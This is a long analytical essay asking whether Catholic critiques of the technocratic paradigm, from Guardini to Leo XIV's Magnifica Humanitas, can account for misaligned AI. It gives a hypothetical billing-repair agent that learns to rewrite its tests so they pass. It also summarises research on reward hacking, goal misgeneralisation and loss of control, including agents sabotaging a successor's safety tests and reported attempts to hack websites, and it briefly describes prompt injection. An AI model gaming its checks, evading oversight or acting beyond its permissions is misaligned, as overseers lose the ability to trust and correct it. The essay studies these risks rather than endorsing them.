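# The Catholic critique of the technocratic paradigm and the danger of misaligned AI

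## What the technocratic paradigm and misalignment mean

The technocratic paradigm is a habit of mind that recent popes blame for much of the harm technology does. People who think this way decide questions by efficiency, control and profit alone, when other considerations should also count. Pope Francis made the idea a theme of papal teaching in *Laudato Si'* (2015), and his successor Leo XIV applied it to artificial intelligence in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and published on 25 May. In AI research, a system is called misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend, even though nobody is misusing it.

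The critique of the technocratic paradigm and the concern about misaligned AI developed separately, and they fit together badly at one point. The papal account locates the danger of technology in people. *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, 2026) quotes Leo's claim that AI "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". It is unclear how this claim applies to a misaligned system, which does what none of those people wanted.

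### The popes' term

Under the definition in paragraph 92 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, people fall into the paradigm when they let "efficiency, control and profit alone" settle their choices, whether in private life, in society or in business. The most important word is "alone". The popes don't object to a hospital scheduling its operating rooms efficiently. Leo objects when technology becomes "the standard by which everything is judged". A hospital would be letting one measure decide everything if it sent patients home because its software showed poor bed turnover, without anyone asking whether they were well.

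The definition describes people and institutions, and it does not require bad intent. A firm whose staff all mean well can fall under it if speed and cost are the only things anyone raises in meetings. This breadth makes it tempting to stretch the idea to cover misaligned machines too.

The idea belongs to Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and conciliar teaching on society and the economy, which *Magnifica Humanitas* calls "Social Doctrine". This teaching begins with *Rerum Novarum* (1891), in which Leo XIII defended workers' rights and criticised both unrestricted capitalism and revolutionary socialism. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Vatican, 2026).

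### How much a Vatican text weighs

An encyclical is a formal papal letter, addressed mainly to bishops but also to other Catholics and to everyone else. Catholic World Report's *What is a papal encyclical?* (2026) places it in the "ordinary magisterium", the pope's everyday teaching authority, so it carries less weight than an infallible definition. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks encyclicals near the top of papal documents by weight, far above addresses, including homilies.

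A note from a Vatican department gets its authority from the pope. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), issued by the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, then the Vatican's doctrine office, states that the office's documents share in the pope's ordinary magisterium if he expressly approves them. *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 note on artificial intelligence, came from that office's successor and the Vatican's department for culture and education.

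Catholics owe even non-definitive teaching of this kind a "religious submission of will and intellect", which means more than outward compliance. But not every sentence in a document requires it. The Diocese of Charleston (2019) says that a single Church document almost always mixes statements of different authority, and may include observations that require no assent. *Donum Veritatis* likewise says that the Church sometimes intervenes in open questions that involve both solid principles and "contingent and conjectural elements", and that it may only be possible to tell them apart with time. By this distinction, the principle that people are responsible for the machines they build seems to bind a Catholic more firmly than any particular view of how trained machines behave. A Catholic who thinks a pope has misjudged how these machines behave need not be rejecting that principle.

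None of this has legal force outside the Church. The Vatican cannot write safety standards or make a company disclose how its systems work, as Shafiabady and colleagues remark, but it can influence the terms in which other people argue. They give the example of the Australian judge H. B. Higgins, who drew on *Rerum Novarum* in 1907 when he set out principles for a fair living wage.

### An agent that alters its tests

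Suppose a company wants an AI agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run programs as well as answer questions, to repair faulty billing software. Nobody has time to read every repair, so the engineers write ten automatic tests. After each attempt, a script runs the tests and returns a score of 1 if all ten pass and 0 if any fails. Training then makes whatever the agent did before getting a 1 more likely on the next attempt. The score measures whether the tests pass, and on most attempts this matches what the engineers want, which is bills that add up.

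The score can differ from the quality of the repair because the test files sit in a folder that the agent can edit. Suppose honest repairs earn a 1 on six attempts in ten, for an average of 0.6. On one attempt the agent happens to change the tests so that they pass whatever the software does, which would earn a 1 every time. Training depends only on the score, so it favours changing the tests, and after enough rounds the agent does so routinely. The bills are still wrong. Neither the engineers nor the customers asked for this, and no intruder arranged it.

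Researchers call the agent's behaviour reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes it as finding unintended shortcuts that score well without fulfilling the intended goal. The engineers gave the agent an imperfect proxy for what they wanted, which is called goal misspecification. Real coding agents can use subtler tricks than the one in my invented example.

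*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on how such habits spread between agents. The training texts written for it describe several: ending the program before a test reaches its check, patching the report of the results, and redefining equality so that any answer counts as a match.

Evidence that this happens outside invented cases is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on whether their tests measured what they claimed to measure and whether the results would carry over to ordinary use. It rated reward hacking "weakly plausible". Two independent studies pointed the same way, and the findings included models that moved from simple gaming to tampering with the reward itself, but the behaviour was rare and nobody had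 confirmed it under natural conditions. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

Misalignment can also arise when the measure looks fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, is harder to trace to human motives than the billing agent's, where a critic can point at engineers who settled for a convenient measure. In the coin experiment, a critic can say at most that the training was too uniform.

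None of this assumes that a machine has a will. The report defines worrying capabilities such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about consciousness. "Pursues an end" is shorthand for a stable pattern of behaviour, so someone who is sure that machines have no intentions can still accept that the billing agent is misaligned.

Whose intentions count is a harder question. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, so a system can be aligned to its developer and to nobody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition, which includes misalignment with users, particular communities or society as a whole. On that definition, a system that obediently exploits tenants for a landlord is misaligned, and the papal critique easily applies because the landlord is the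 source of the problem. Whether the critique applies is hard to judge only for misalignment in the narrower sense, where a system departs from what its own makers or users intended.

### Misuse, accident and bias

The same billing agent can show how misalignment differs from neighbouring problems. If a manager tells it to alter the tests so that a customer will accept broken software, that is misuse, because somebody got what he wanted, even though the altered file may be identical, line for line. If the agent repairs the software as asked but gets a tax rate wrong in a place no test covers, that is an accident, a failure of competence at the right task. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, which the report classifies as a reliability problem.

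Bias is closer to misalignment than the other two, since often nobody intended it either. Suppose the company trains a model on its clerks' past decisions, and the model flags invoices from foreign suppliers because the clerks used to. The model has faithfully reproduced a human pattern that was in the records before the model existed, so someone who applies the critique and looks for the people behind the machine will find them quickly.

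Some cases fit more than one category. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent that reads them turns against its own user. This is misuse by the attacker, but to the user it is a betrayal by the agent. Authors also categorise the risks differently. According to the policy institute IISD, the 2026 international report divides them into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common headings. Structural risks are, roughly, harms that arise from competition and institutions and have no single culprit. The technocratic paradigm seems to fit under both misuse and structural risk, but whether it also fits under misalignment is disputed.

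### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Definitions differ on how lasting the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also counts temporary loss. An agent that escapes its limits for a weekend would therefore count only under the second definition. Uuk and colleagues report a scheme from earlier research that avoids this disagreement by distinguishing three grades: deviation, as with the billing agent, which causes little harm and is easily stopped; bounded loss of control, which is severe but can be interrupted; and strict loss of control, which is severe and lasting.

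In active loss of control, an AI system gets around human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate one decision after another, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the whole is too complex for them to oversee. This passive form is usually called gradual disempowerment, and it resembles a concern of Catholic social teaching, that people give up their own judgement because a technique is quicker.

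Alignment and control are different properties. A system that robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards work. If developers lock the test folder, for example, the billing agent can no longer alter the tests, whatever its training inclines it to do. Control can also fail without misalignment, for instance when someone deliberately instructs a system to undermine oversight.

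According to the international report, the severe scenarios require a system that is able to undermine control, is inclined to do so, and is deployed in a setting that gives it the access it needs. The report's assessment in February 2026 was that systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Experts disagreed widely, and some found the catastrophic versions implausible. That assessment has quickly become outdated. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, misaligned agents have since tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The paper also describes how a small fault might grow if companies hand AI research itself to AI agents. A misaligned agent could sabotage its successor's safety tests, much as the agent in the billing example altered its tests. The developer could then deploy the successor without knowing this,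 and each generation would be more capable than the last.

### Three answers, and what would count for them

One answer to the opening question is that the critique already covers misalignment, as another case of the technocratic paradigm. On this view, people rewarded a score because it was easy to measure, rushed training because their rivals did, and got a machine that optimizes for the score. A second answer is that the critique does not cover misalignment, because even careful and generous people can train a system that does what they did not intend, and moral reform does not fix a training method. A third answer is that the Church is right not to take up the concern. Those who give this answer think that talk of machines with their own aims flatters the industry or draws attention away from the people who are doing harm now.

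The critique can account for misalignment only if its diagnosis fits the case. One way to check is to imagine the same agent and the same ten tests at a charity with no investors, rivals or deadline. If the engineers there notice the altered tests and redesign the score, then haste and profit caused much of the harm, and the critique has explained it. If the agent still alters the tests and nobody notices, the critique has explained, at most, why companies accept the risk. Real incidents rarely allow so clean a comparison, but one can still ask whether the record of each points to pressure on the makers or to the training method itself.

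The critique's remedies must also cover this case. Someone who follows its advice on ethical oversight and responsible governance, without drawing on AI safety research, should arrive at a precaution that would catch the altered tests, such as having a person read the repairs. Rules that settle only who is liable afterwards would not be enough. Neither would a passing mention of lost control in a papal text, since a writer can name a danger that his account does not explain.

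Crowding out is the claim that the critique makes misalignment less visible or less credible to its audiences than it would otherwise be. Testing this requires a comparison, not just a closer reading of the encyclical. The comparison could be between Catholic universities or legislators who have adopted the papal language and similar bodies that have not, or between what the same people discussed before and after May 2026. The most direct evidence would be someone dismissing a documented case of unintended behaviour on the ground that machines only ever carry out human purposes, and citing the critique as the reason. Silence is much weaker evidence, since a pastoral letter on wages, for example, has no reason to discuss reward hacking. A rise in attention after the encyclical also proves little, because the news of 2026 has increased attention to misaligned agents in most places, and the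 comparison has to allow for that. The critique could also cover misalignment in principle while its readers, in practice, hear only about greedy companies. People who think the Church is right to decline the concern would consider a drop in attention an improvement, so whether crowding out is a harm depends on how real the danger is.

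## How popes from Paul VI to Francis traced technological danger to human power

The popes who wrote about technology before Leo XIV gave similar explanations of its dangers, arguing that people gain power faster than they learn to use it well. Francis took some of his wording from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German theologian. Whether the critique can account for a machine that does what nobody wanted depends a good deal on what they and Guardini thought happens to power once people stop directing it.

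### Guardini on power and responsibility

Guardini published *The End of the Modern World* in 1950 and its sequel, *Power and Responsibility*, in 1951, when his readers had recently seen the destruction a technically advanced state could cause. The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age* places both books in the context of two world wars and the devastation caused by citizens of Germany, his adopted country.

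Guardini argued that an increase in power is not always an improvement, though modern people tend to assume it is. Power makes bad things possible along with good ones, and its effect depends on how well people use it. In sentences that Francis later quoted, he wrote that contemporary man "has not been trained to use power well" and that the risk of misuse "is growing day by day". Technology can grow without harm if moral maturity keeps pace. The danger comes from the gap between them, which can widen even if nobody becomes any worse. A driver who gets a faster car every year but no more lessons becomes more dangerous even if he drives as he always did.

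Guardini also explained why people are slow to learn. They seldom see the use of power as a choice. They appeal to "alleged necessity", meaning usefulness or security, so nobody feels responsible. If two enemy governments each build a weapon because the other is building one, nobody in either one regards it as his own decision.

Readers of Guardini usually take him to mean that power nobody answers for falls to other forces. He used the religious word "demonic" for the result, but he did not think that machines were possessed or that technology was evil in itself. He thought people who blamed the demonic character of technology were avoiding the plainer fact that nobody had developed an ethic of power.

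The exact wording matters for misaligned AI. Guardini used "Mass Man" for an anonymous type of person he saw emerging, who is content to let the standards of his own machines shape him. In The Distributist Review's paraphrase, such a person "lets technology push him in whatever direction it will go", so technology pushes him only because he lets it. A passage from Guardini's *Das Ende der Neuzeit* (1950), the German original of *The End of the Modern World*, may go further. He writes that courage must resist "the chaos that grows within the very work of the human being". The phrase is weak evidence because "work" can mean what people do or what they have made, but it does locate the disorder somewhere other than in a bad intention.

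So Guardini allows for technology that escapes its users, though he seems to think they give up control of it first. This fits the engineers in the billing example if they left the test folder open because a deadline "required" it. It is less clear what he would say about engineers who took every precaution they knew of and still missed the altered tests.

Guardini's remedies are personal virtues. People need a serious concern for truth, which includes asking what lies behind talk of progress and the mastery of nature. They also need the courage to go against majority opinion and enough self-discipline to be inwardly free of their gadgets. These virtues would help with the billing agent if they led somebody to open the test files. *The Government of Evil Machines* (2021) notes that scholars usually answer the danger of intelligent machines with ethical rules for the machines and the people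 who handle them. It uses Guardini's theology to examine the idea that ethics governs such machines.

### Paul VI, John Paul II and Benedict XVI

Paul VI spoke about computers as early as June 1964, when he addressed the staff of a centre for automated language analysis at the Aloysianum, a Jesuit college in Italy. Francis later credited him with already noticing the mixture of enthusiasm and fear that AI provokes. Paul VI gave his starkest warning to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, saying that an "ecological catastrophe" was possible. As Francis quotes him in paragraph 4 of *Laudato Si'*, the most extraordinary scientific and technical advances "will definitively turn against man" unless social and moral progress accompanies them. Paul VI attributes this harm to advances without moral progress and does not accuse anyone of intending it.

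John Paul II took up the same fear in his first encyclical, *Redemptor Hominis* (1979), in a section headed "What modern man is afraid of". He writes that people seem to live under threat from what they produce, and that the threat arises "all too soon, and often in an unforeseeable way". He is less worried about alienation, in which someone takes away what a worker has made, than about products harming their makers through the indirect consequences of their effects. A small example would be a mill owner who drinks from the river into which his dye runs. John Paul II adds that people fear only the part of their work that contains a special share of their genius, because it could become the means of "unimaginable self-destruction". Readers in 1979 would have thought of nuclear weapons.

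John Paul II explains this by the gap that Guardini had described: technological development demands a matching development of morals, but morals lag behind. In the next section of the encyclical he comes closer to the problem of unintended results. He says that a purely materialistic civilisation makes people slaves of their own products, and concedes that this sometimes happens "contrary to the intentions and the very premises of its pioneers". Even where no individual intended the result, he still names a human cause, a civilisation that cares only for material things.

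The harms John Paul II lists also differ from a misaligned agent in how they respond to inspection. Testing the water does not change a polluted river, but the billing agent in the earlier example learned to pass its inspection. His remedies suit pollution better than misaligned AI. He asks for the priority of ethics over technology and of persons over things, a long-range humanistic plan for technology, fairer mechanisms of trade, and a "true conversion of mind, will and heart".

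Benedict XVI (2009) devoted a chapter of *Caritas in Veritate* to technology. He argues that nobody creates himself from nothing, because each of us builds on a self we did not choose, and that a person who claims sole credit for what he becomes has gone wrong. Humanity makes the same mistake, he says, when it thinks it can re-create itself through the "wonders" of technology. He calls this "Promethean presumption", after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. When he presented the encyclical on 8 July 2009, he listed among its principles the rejection of the idea that man "is the absolute author of his own destiny".

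He then describes how the presumption spreads when people attend so closely to "how" questions that they neglect the "why" questions. Technology, which they made as a tool of freedom, starts to look like freedom without limits. Eventually they treat whatever is possible as true and judge only by efficiency and usefulness. By then they make every judgement from inside a technocratic outlook, to which they "belong structurally", and have no other standpoint to notice it from. His example is development policy, which experts often treat as a matter of financial engineering and lower tariffs, with mixed results.

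Of all these popes, Benedict insists most firmly that people stay responsible for what their devices do. Even when we work through satellites or remote electronic signals, he writes, "our actions always remain human". This was easy to accept in 2009, when satellites did roughly what their operators told them to do. He also denies that "automatic or impersonal forces", whether in the market or international politics, can guarantee development, which he thinks needs upright people in finance and government. A reader could extend this into a warning against relying on safety mechanisms instead of conscience. But Benedict considers professional competence as necessary as moral consistency, so he can hardly have thought that good character could replace engineering.

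### The argument of *Laudato Si'*

Francis brought these ideas together in the third chapter of *Laudato Si'*, "The Human Roots of the Ecological Crisis". He starts with gratitude for two centuries of invention, from steam engines to robotics, and mentions the beauty of aircraft and skyscrapers, but the rest of his argument is mostly about power.

In paragraph 104 of *Laudato si'*, Francis says that nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology have given tremendous power to humanity, or more precisely to those with the knowledge and, above all, the money to use them. He mentions the atomic bombs of the Second World War and the technology with which totalitarian regimes killed millions, and concludes that it is "extremely risky" for a small part of humanity to hold such power.

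Paragraph 105 adds Guardini's claim that nobody has been trained to use power well. Francis grants that "superficial mechanisms" of control exist, but he finds no sound ethics or culture capable of teaching self-restraint. He also writes that our freedom fades when we hand it over to the "blind forces" of the unconscious, immediate needs, self-interest and violence. This is perhaps the closest he comes in this chapter to Guardini's thought about power that passes to other forces, though all the forces Francis lists operate in people.

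Concentrated power and poor training would be dangerous whatever people believed about nature. In paragraph 106 of *Laudato Si'*, Francis describes what he thinks is the deeper problem, an attitude in which a subject studies an object by rational procedures and gains control over it, as if it were formless material. People have always intervened in nature, he says, but for a long time they worked with the possibilities that things offered. A windmill, for instance, uses the wind as it comes, while a strip mine removes whatever lies above the coal. The newer attitude makes unlimited growth seem plausible because it assumes an unlimited supply of the earth's goods.

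In paragraph 107, Francis says that people then apply this method to everything, including social life. He adds that technological products are "not neutral", because they create a framework that conditions how people live, often along lines that suit powerful groups. A suburb built for cars illustrates his point, because its houses and shops are so far apart that a family needs a car whether or not it approves of cars. The decision about roads looked purely practical, but it was also a decision about what kind of society to have.

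In paragraph 108, which contains the strongest language in the chapter, Francis says that using technology as "a mere instrument" is nowadays inconceivable, since it is so hard to use its resources without falling under its internal logic. Technology tends to draw everything into an "ironclad logic". He quotes Guardini again, saying that technology moves forward "neither for profit nor for the well-being of the human race", and that its motive is power, "a lordship over all". This suggests that the drive for mastery would continue even if nobody made money from it. The engineers in the previous section's charity example have no investors and no deadline, but a follower of Guardini could still find the paradigm at work if the engineers cared only about getting the agent to perform.

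Francis nonetheless gives profit a large place. In paragraph 109 he writes that the economy accepts every technological advance with a view to profit and without concern for the harm it may do. In paragraph 110 he adds that specialisation is useful for particular applications but makes it difficult to see the whole. He therefore argues in paragraph 111 that to seek only a technical remedy for each environmental problem is to separate things that belong together, and to "mask the true and deepest problems of the global system". Francis does not call technical remedies such as chimney filters useless, but he thinks a society that relies on them alone will soon need another remedy for a different problem.

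Despite this bleak description, Francis is confident in paragraph 112 that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology". He says this already happens when cooperatives of small producers adopt less polluting methods, or when people use technology mainly to solve others' concrete problems. He calls for a "bold cultural revolution" and says nobody proposes a return to the Stone Age, but people do need to slow down.

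In paragraphs 115 to 121 of *Laudato Si'*, Francis traces this pattern to a mistaken anthropocentrism, in which human beings put themselves in the place of God and treat everything else as raw material. He admits that Christians share the blame, because they often taught a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world" when they should have understood the biblical "dominion" over creation as stewardship. He quotes John Paul II's remark that man, by setting himself up in place of God, ends by "provoking a rebellion on the part of nature". He also worries about the opposite error, in which people regard themselves as products of chance like everything else and feel less responsible for looking after the world. He therefore rejects misplaced human pride but insists on human uniqueness, which makes it awkward for him to imagine a machine as an agent with purposes of its own.

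### Vagueness and pessimism

Critics can fairly ask what the technocratic paradigm does not cover. In a single chapter, Francis connects it with pollution, financial crises, drab apartment blocks, anxiety and a lost sense of purpose. An idea that fits so many complaints may not explain any of them in particular, since it is hard to think of a modern ill that would count against it. A defender can point to paragraph 112, where Francis gives examples of technology that escapes the paradigm, and to the word "alone" in Leo XIV's later definition. These replies show that the idea excludes something, but they are less help in judging whether a particular technology falls under it before any harm has occurred.

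Economists object more specifically to the claim that the economy accepts every profitable technology without regard to harm, because companies do abandon products when the law makes them pay for the damage. Much pollution happens because polluters bear none of its cost, and a tax can change that even if nobody's view of nature changes. Francis gives an example that supports them in *Laudate Deum* (2023), his later exhortation on climate change. Countries protected the ozone layer, he writes, and "when there was a will, very significant results were obtained". They did it by agreeing to phase out particular chemicals, without a cultural revolution.

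Francis's defenders could answer that he finds a will to act lacking elsewhere, and that he says only that the market cannot guarantee human development "by itself". The Distributist Review's *Laudato Si' and the Critique of the Technocratic Paradigm* calls the critique the encyclical's major achievement. It places Francis in a line of popes from Leo XIII to Benedict XVI who taught that neither efficiency nor the profits of the powerful can rightly override the economy's task of serving people. On this reading, Francis ranks serving people above efficiency and profit, and a carbon tax is compatible with that ranking. This defence seems right about his principle, but the sentence about the economy in paragraph 109 is still too sweeping. The ozone treaty also suggests that a narrow technical and legal remedy can sometimes be enough, which is relevant to hopes for such a remedy in AI.

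Francis also faces the charge of fatalism, because advice to redirect technology is pointless if its logic is ironclad. He does not address this directly. Paragraphs 108 and 112 of *Laudato Si'* are consistent if the first describes the position of one person surrounded by technology and the second describes what groups can do when they change their aims together. For example, a family in a suburb built for cars cannot give up its car, but the town can build a tram. If this is what Francis meant, he thought communities could control technology much more easily than individuals could.

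### Francis on artificial intelligence

*Laudato Si'* hardly touches on AI. In *Laudate Deum* (October 2023), Francis presents it as a new advance of the same technocratic paradigm. He writes that AI and other recent innovations start from the notion of a human being without limits, whose abilities technology can expand forever, and so the paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself". He asks again in whose hands all this power lies, and warns that people have become "highly dangerous beings" without realising it and that their progress is turning against them. These passages concern what people hope to get from AI and do not discuss how the systems behave.

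Two months later, Francis came closer to that subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He observes that as algorithms grow faster and more complex, it becomes harder to understand why they produced a particular result. He mentions systems that "hallucinate", making plausible but unfounded statements. He also says that it is not enough to presume that designers will act ethically, and calls for bodies to examine the ethical questions and for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. A reader worried about misalignment could support all of this.

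Francis also writes in the message that, in an obsessive desire to control everything, "we risk losing control over ourselves". Of all the phrases in the message, this one sounds most like AI researchers' worry about losing control of machines, but Francis is describing people who can no longer govern their own desires because they have forgotten that they are mortal and limited. The two could be connected, since a company that cannot bear to fall behind may release a system it cannot supervise, but either kind of loss can happen without the other.

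Francis writes that the purpose and meaning of what "intelligent" machines do will continue to be "determined or enabled by human beings". His main fear here is that nobody will be able to tell which criteria lay behind a decision, so producers can evade responsibility for it. This assumes that some person is responsible for the decision.

In June 2024 Francis addressed the leaders of the G7 in southern Italy. The Vatican published his speech in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He starts from the view that AI is "above all else a tool", and compares it with the flint knives that people once used both to cut hides and to kill each other. But the person holding a knife controls it, he says, whereas AI can adapt to its task on its own and, if its makers design it that way, can make choices "independent of the person in order to achieve the intended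 goal". He calls it a tool *sui generis*, in a class of its own.

Francis distinguishes choosing from deciding. A machine chooses among possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference, while a person can also decide, which involves weighing values and needs practical wisdom. His example is software that helps judges by predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, partly from details such as a parking fine left unpaid years before. The judge may still sign the order, but in practice the program may determine the outcome, a small example of passive loss of control. Francis therefore asks for "proper human control" over what AI programs choose, and says that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

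Francis also says that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers" who set its original purposes. He expects this to become truer as programs communicate directly with each other to improve their performance, and he notes that even programmers struggle to understand how the most sophisticated algorithms reach their results. His statement comes closer than any earlier one discussed here to describing technology that escapes its makers' control.

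There are reasons not to rely too heavily on it. It comes from an address, not an encyclical, and because of time limits Francis read only part of his speech aloud, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, although the full text entered the official record. His account of the technology is also uneven. He says that generative AI searches large stores of data and rearranges what it finds, but language models produce text from patterns learned in training and need not look anything up. Most importantly, he describes a machine that chooses for itself how to reach "the intended goal", whereas the misaligned billing agent learned to pursue a goal its engineers did not intend.

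Later Vatican documents continued this line of thought, including the note *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025) and Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has a heading on the technocratic paradigm and "digital power."

### What people will and what nobody wills

Guardini and the popes give two accounts of technological danger and rarely say when they switch between them.

On one account, the harm comes from what people intend. A few people use great power for themselves, nations use technology to dominate other nations, or the producers of an AI system use its complexity to avoid responsibility. Francis has this in mind when he asks who holds the power and when he says that products shape society to suit powerful groups. If so, it makes sense to look for whoever benefits, and the remedy is to restrain those people or change what they want.

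In the other account, a process continues whether or not anyone wants it to, and the clearest example is the climate. In paragraph 17 of *Laudate Deum*, Francis describes small changes that set off larger ones, such as melting ice sheets and thawing permafrost, until "no intervention will be able to halt a process once begun". He concedes that some apocalyptic predictions seem unreasonable and that nobody can be certain this will happen, but he thinks it is a real possibility that people should not ignore. Nothing in the paragraph depends on anyone's motives. Greed may explain why people burn so much fuel and do not stop, but carbon dioxide from a hospital boiler warms the planet as much as the same amount from a private jet.

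The "ironclad logic" of technology is also a process, but people keep it going. Each company adopts a machine because its competitors have, and customers then adjust to what the companies offer. Perhaps nobody intends the whole result, though everyone intends a small part of it. One company reforming would change little, but enough companies acting together could stop the process. In the same way, John Paul II's well-meaning pioneers can end up founding a civilisation that enslaves people to things.

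The process that Francis described to the G7 differs from both because it happens inside the tool, where there is no competitor to negotiate with and no natural system that existed before people interfered. A company built the tool, but the tool may still do something that neither the company nor its customers chose. Francis discussed this possibility in a few sentences, then returned to bias, education and politics.

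How one reads the critique depends largely on how one connects these two accounts. Guardini and the popes generally put the will first, arguing that people abdicate responsibility or fail to grow morally, and so lose control of a process they could have governed. This view can explain why a company exposed itself to a misaligned agent. It has more difficulty explaining how people who did not abdicate responsibility could lose control of a process. The climate example shows that this is at least conceivable, since a modest and generous society that knew nothing about carbon dioxide would also have warmed the planet.

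The peace message's line about purposes that human beings have "determined or enabled" fits either reading. The engineers in the billing example enabled the agent to alter its tests by leaving the test folder editable, but they did not determine that it would. Francis does not say whether the difference between the two verbs matters.

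## How Magnifica Humanitas describes the danger of AI

Francis explained technological danger by what people want and by processes that nobody steers, and Leo XIV adopted both explanations. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he relies mainly on what people want. He writes about ambitious builders, private digital power and an anti-human vision, and he argues that technology acquires the traits of the people behind it. Paragraph 98 fits this explanation least well, since he writes there that AI is "cultivated" more than "built" and that its inner workings remain unknown. This raises the question of how many of an AI's traits come from the people who cultivate it.

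### Two building projects

In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo compares the Tower of Babel with the Jerusalem that Nehemiah rebuilt. The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) quotes his statement that humanity "now faces a decisive choice", in which one option is to build a new Tower of Babel.

In the Book of Genesis, the people of Babel share one language, bake bricks and start building a city with a tower that will reach the sky. They want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered over the earth. God confuses their language, so they stop building and scatter. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission to repair the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Families and guilds each repair a section, in some cases the one opposite their own house, and they keep weapons at hand when hostile neighbours threaten them. Nehemiah also makes the rich give back fields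 they have taken from people in debt.

Both stories are about construction, but they differ in who takes part and what the builders want from the result. The contrast is therefore not between using technology and doing without it. Anyone can similarly ask who makes the decisions at an AI company, who gains and whether the people affected take part in the building, without knowing how the company's models work.

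The images of Babel and Jerusalem are less useful for thinking about misalignment, because neither structure acts on its own. The danger at Babel comes from the builders' ambition, and the danger at Jerusalem comes from enemies outside and creditors inside. Babel comes closer, since people who build to avoid being scattered end up scattered. But God scatters them because of what they are attempting, not because the tower does something they didn't intend. The story fits an industry that overreaches and suffers for it better than it fits a careful team whose system learns the wrong thing.

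### Machines with their makers' characteristics

Leo writes in paragraph 9 that technology "takes on the characteristics" of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. The Vatican had made a similar claim in paragraph 41 of *Antiqua et Nova*, its January 2025 note on AI, which says that technological products reflect the worldview of their "developers, owners, users, and regulators". A footnote to that sentence cites Francis's G7 address, where he said that technology always includes, more or less explicitly, the worldview of the people who invented and developed it.

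The claim in paragraph 9 is easy to accept if it means that people leave traces on what they make, whether or not they intend to. A child can pick up a parent's bad temper against the parent's wishes, and the billing agent described earlier picked up its engineers' preference for whatever was easy to score. On this reading, the paragraph is compatible with misaligned systems and even helps explain them.

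It also allows for harm that nobody intends, because the four groups want different things. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that gives medical advice. The developers want it to be helpful, the investors want people to come back, the regulator wants it to avoid giving a diagnosis, and the patients want to hear that they are fine. Training under all four pressures could produce a chatbot that reassures people who ought to be in hospital.

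The claim is doubtful if it means that a system's behaviour can be inferred from the character of the people around it. If the researchers in the coin experiment had moved the coin around during training, the agent would probably have learned to look for it. The same people, with the same funding and under the same laws, would then have produced a different agent. Leo's sentence applies equally to both agents, so it can't explain why one of them fails.

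### Efficiency, private power and the values in a design

In paragraphs 92 to 96 Leo connects the technocratic paradigm with private digital power. He defines the paradigm as letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Paragraph 54 of *Antiqua et Nova* defines it as the belief that all the world's problems are "solvable through technological means alone", so a person can fit one definition but not the other.

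A researcher who expects better training methods to solve misalignment, without any change in law or in how companies behave, fits the 2025 definition because she is relying on technology alone. She fits Leo's only if efficiency, control or profit decides the question for her, and she may be a modestly paid academic who is simply frightened of what the systems could do. Leo's definition is therefore easier for someone working on AI safety to accept.

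In Magnifica Humanitas, Leo lists control among the things that must not decide alone, while AI safety researchers want more control. The two uses of the word are compatible, because being able to switch off a machine is different from wanting mastery over everything. But a Catholic reader who has learned to see "control" as a symptom of the technocratic paradigm may be slower to understand why an AI laboratory should want it.

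The earlier note gives a more detailed argument about corporate power than the definition does. In paragraph 53, it warns that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI. It adds that no single person can fully oversee the vast datasets involved, which makes it unclear who is accountable, so someone could manipulate AI for personal or corporate gain, or to steer public opinion. Opacity matters in this argument because it helps people hide such manipulation. The argument does not cover an opaque system that has learned something harmful without anyone manipulating it.

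Leo argues in paragraph 104 that design choices embody values. A video service that ranks clips by minutes watched treats attention as what matters, even if nobody at the company ever said so. Similarly, the engineers who relied on ten automatic tests instead of having a person read the repairs valued speed over care. Leo's argument usefully corrects the idea that engineering is neutral until somebody misuses the product.

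The point applies most clearly when someone could have identified the choice beforehand, as when a designer decides what to reward, what data to use and which files to lock. Training then produces many other traits that correspond to no particular decision, and it is an open question whether those traits embody values in Leo's sense. A critic could say that choosing a method with such unpredictable results is itself a value-laden choice. That seems right, but it is a judgement on the decision to use the method and can't be used to predict which traits will appear.

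### The anti-human vision

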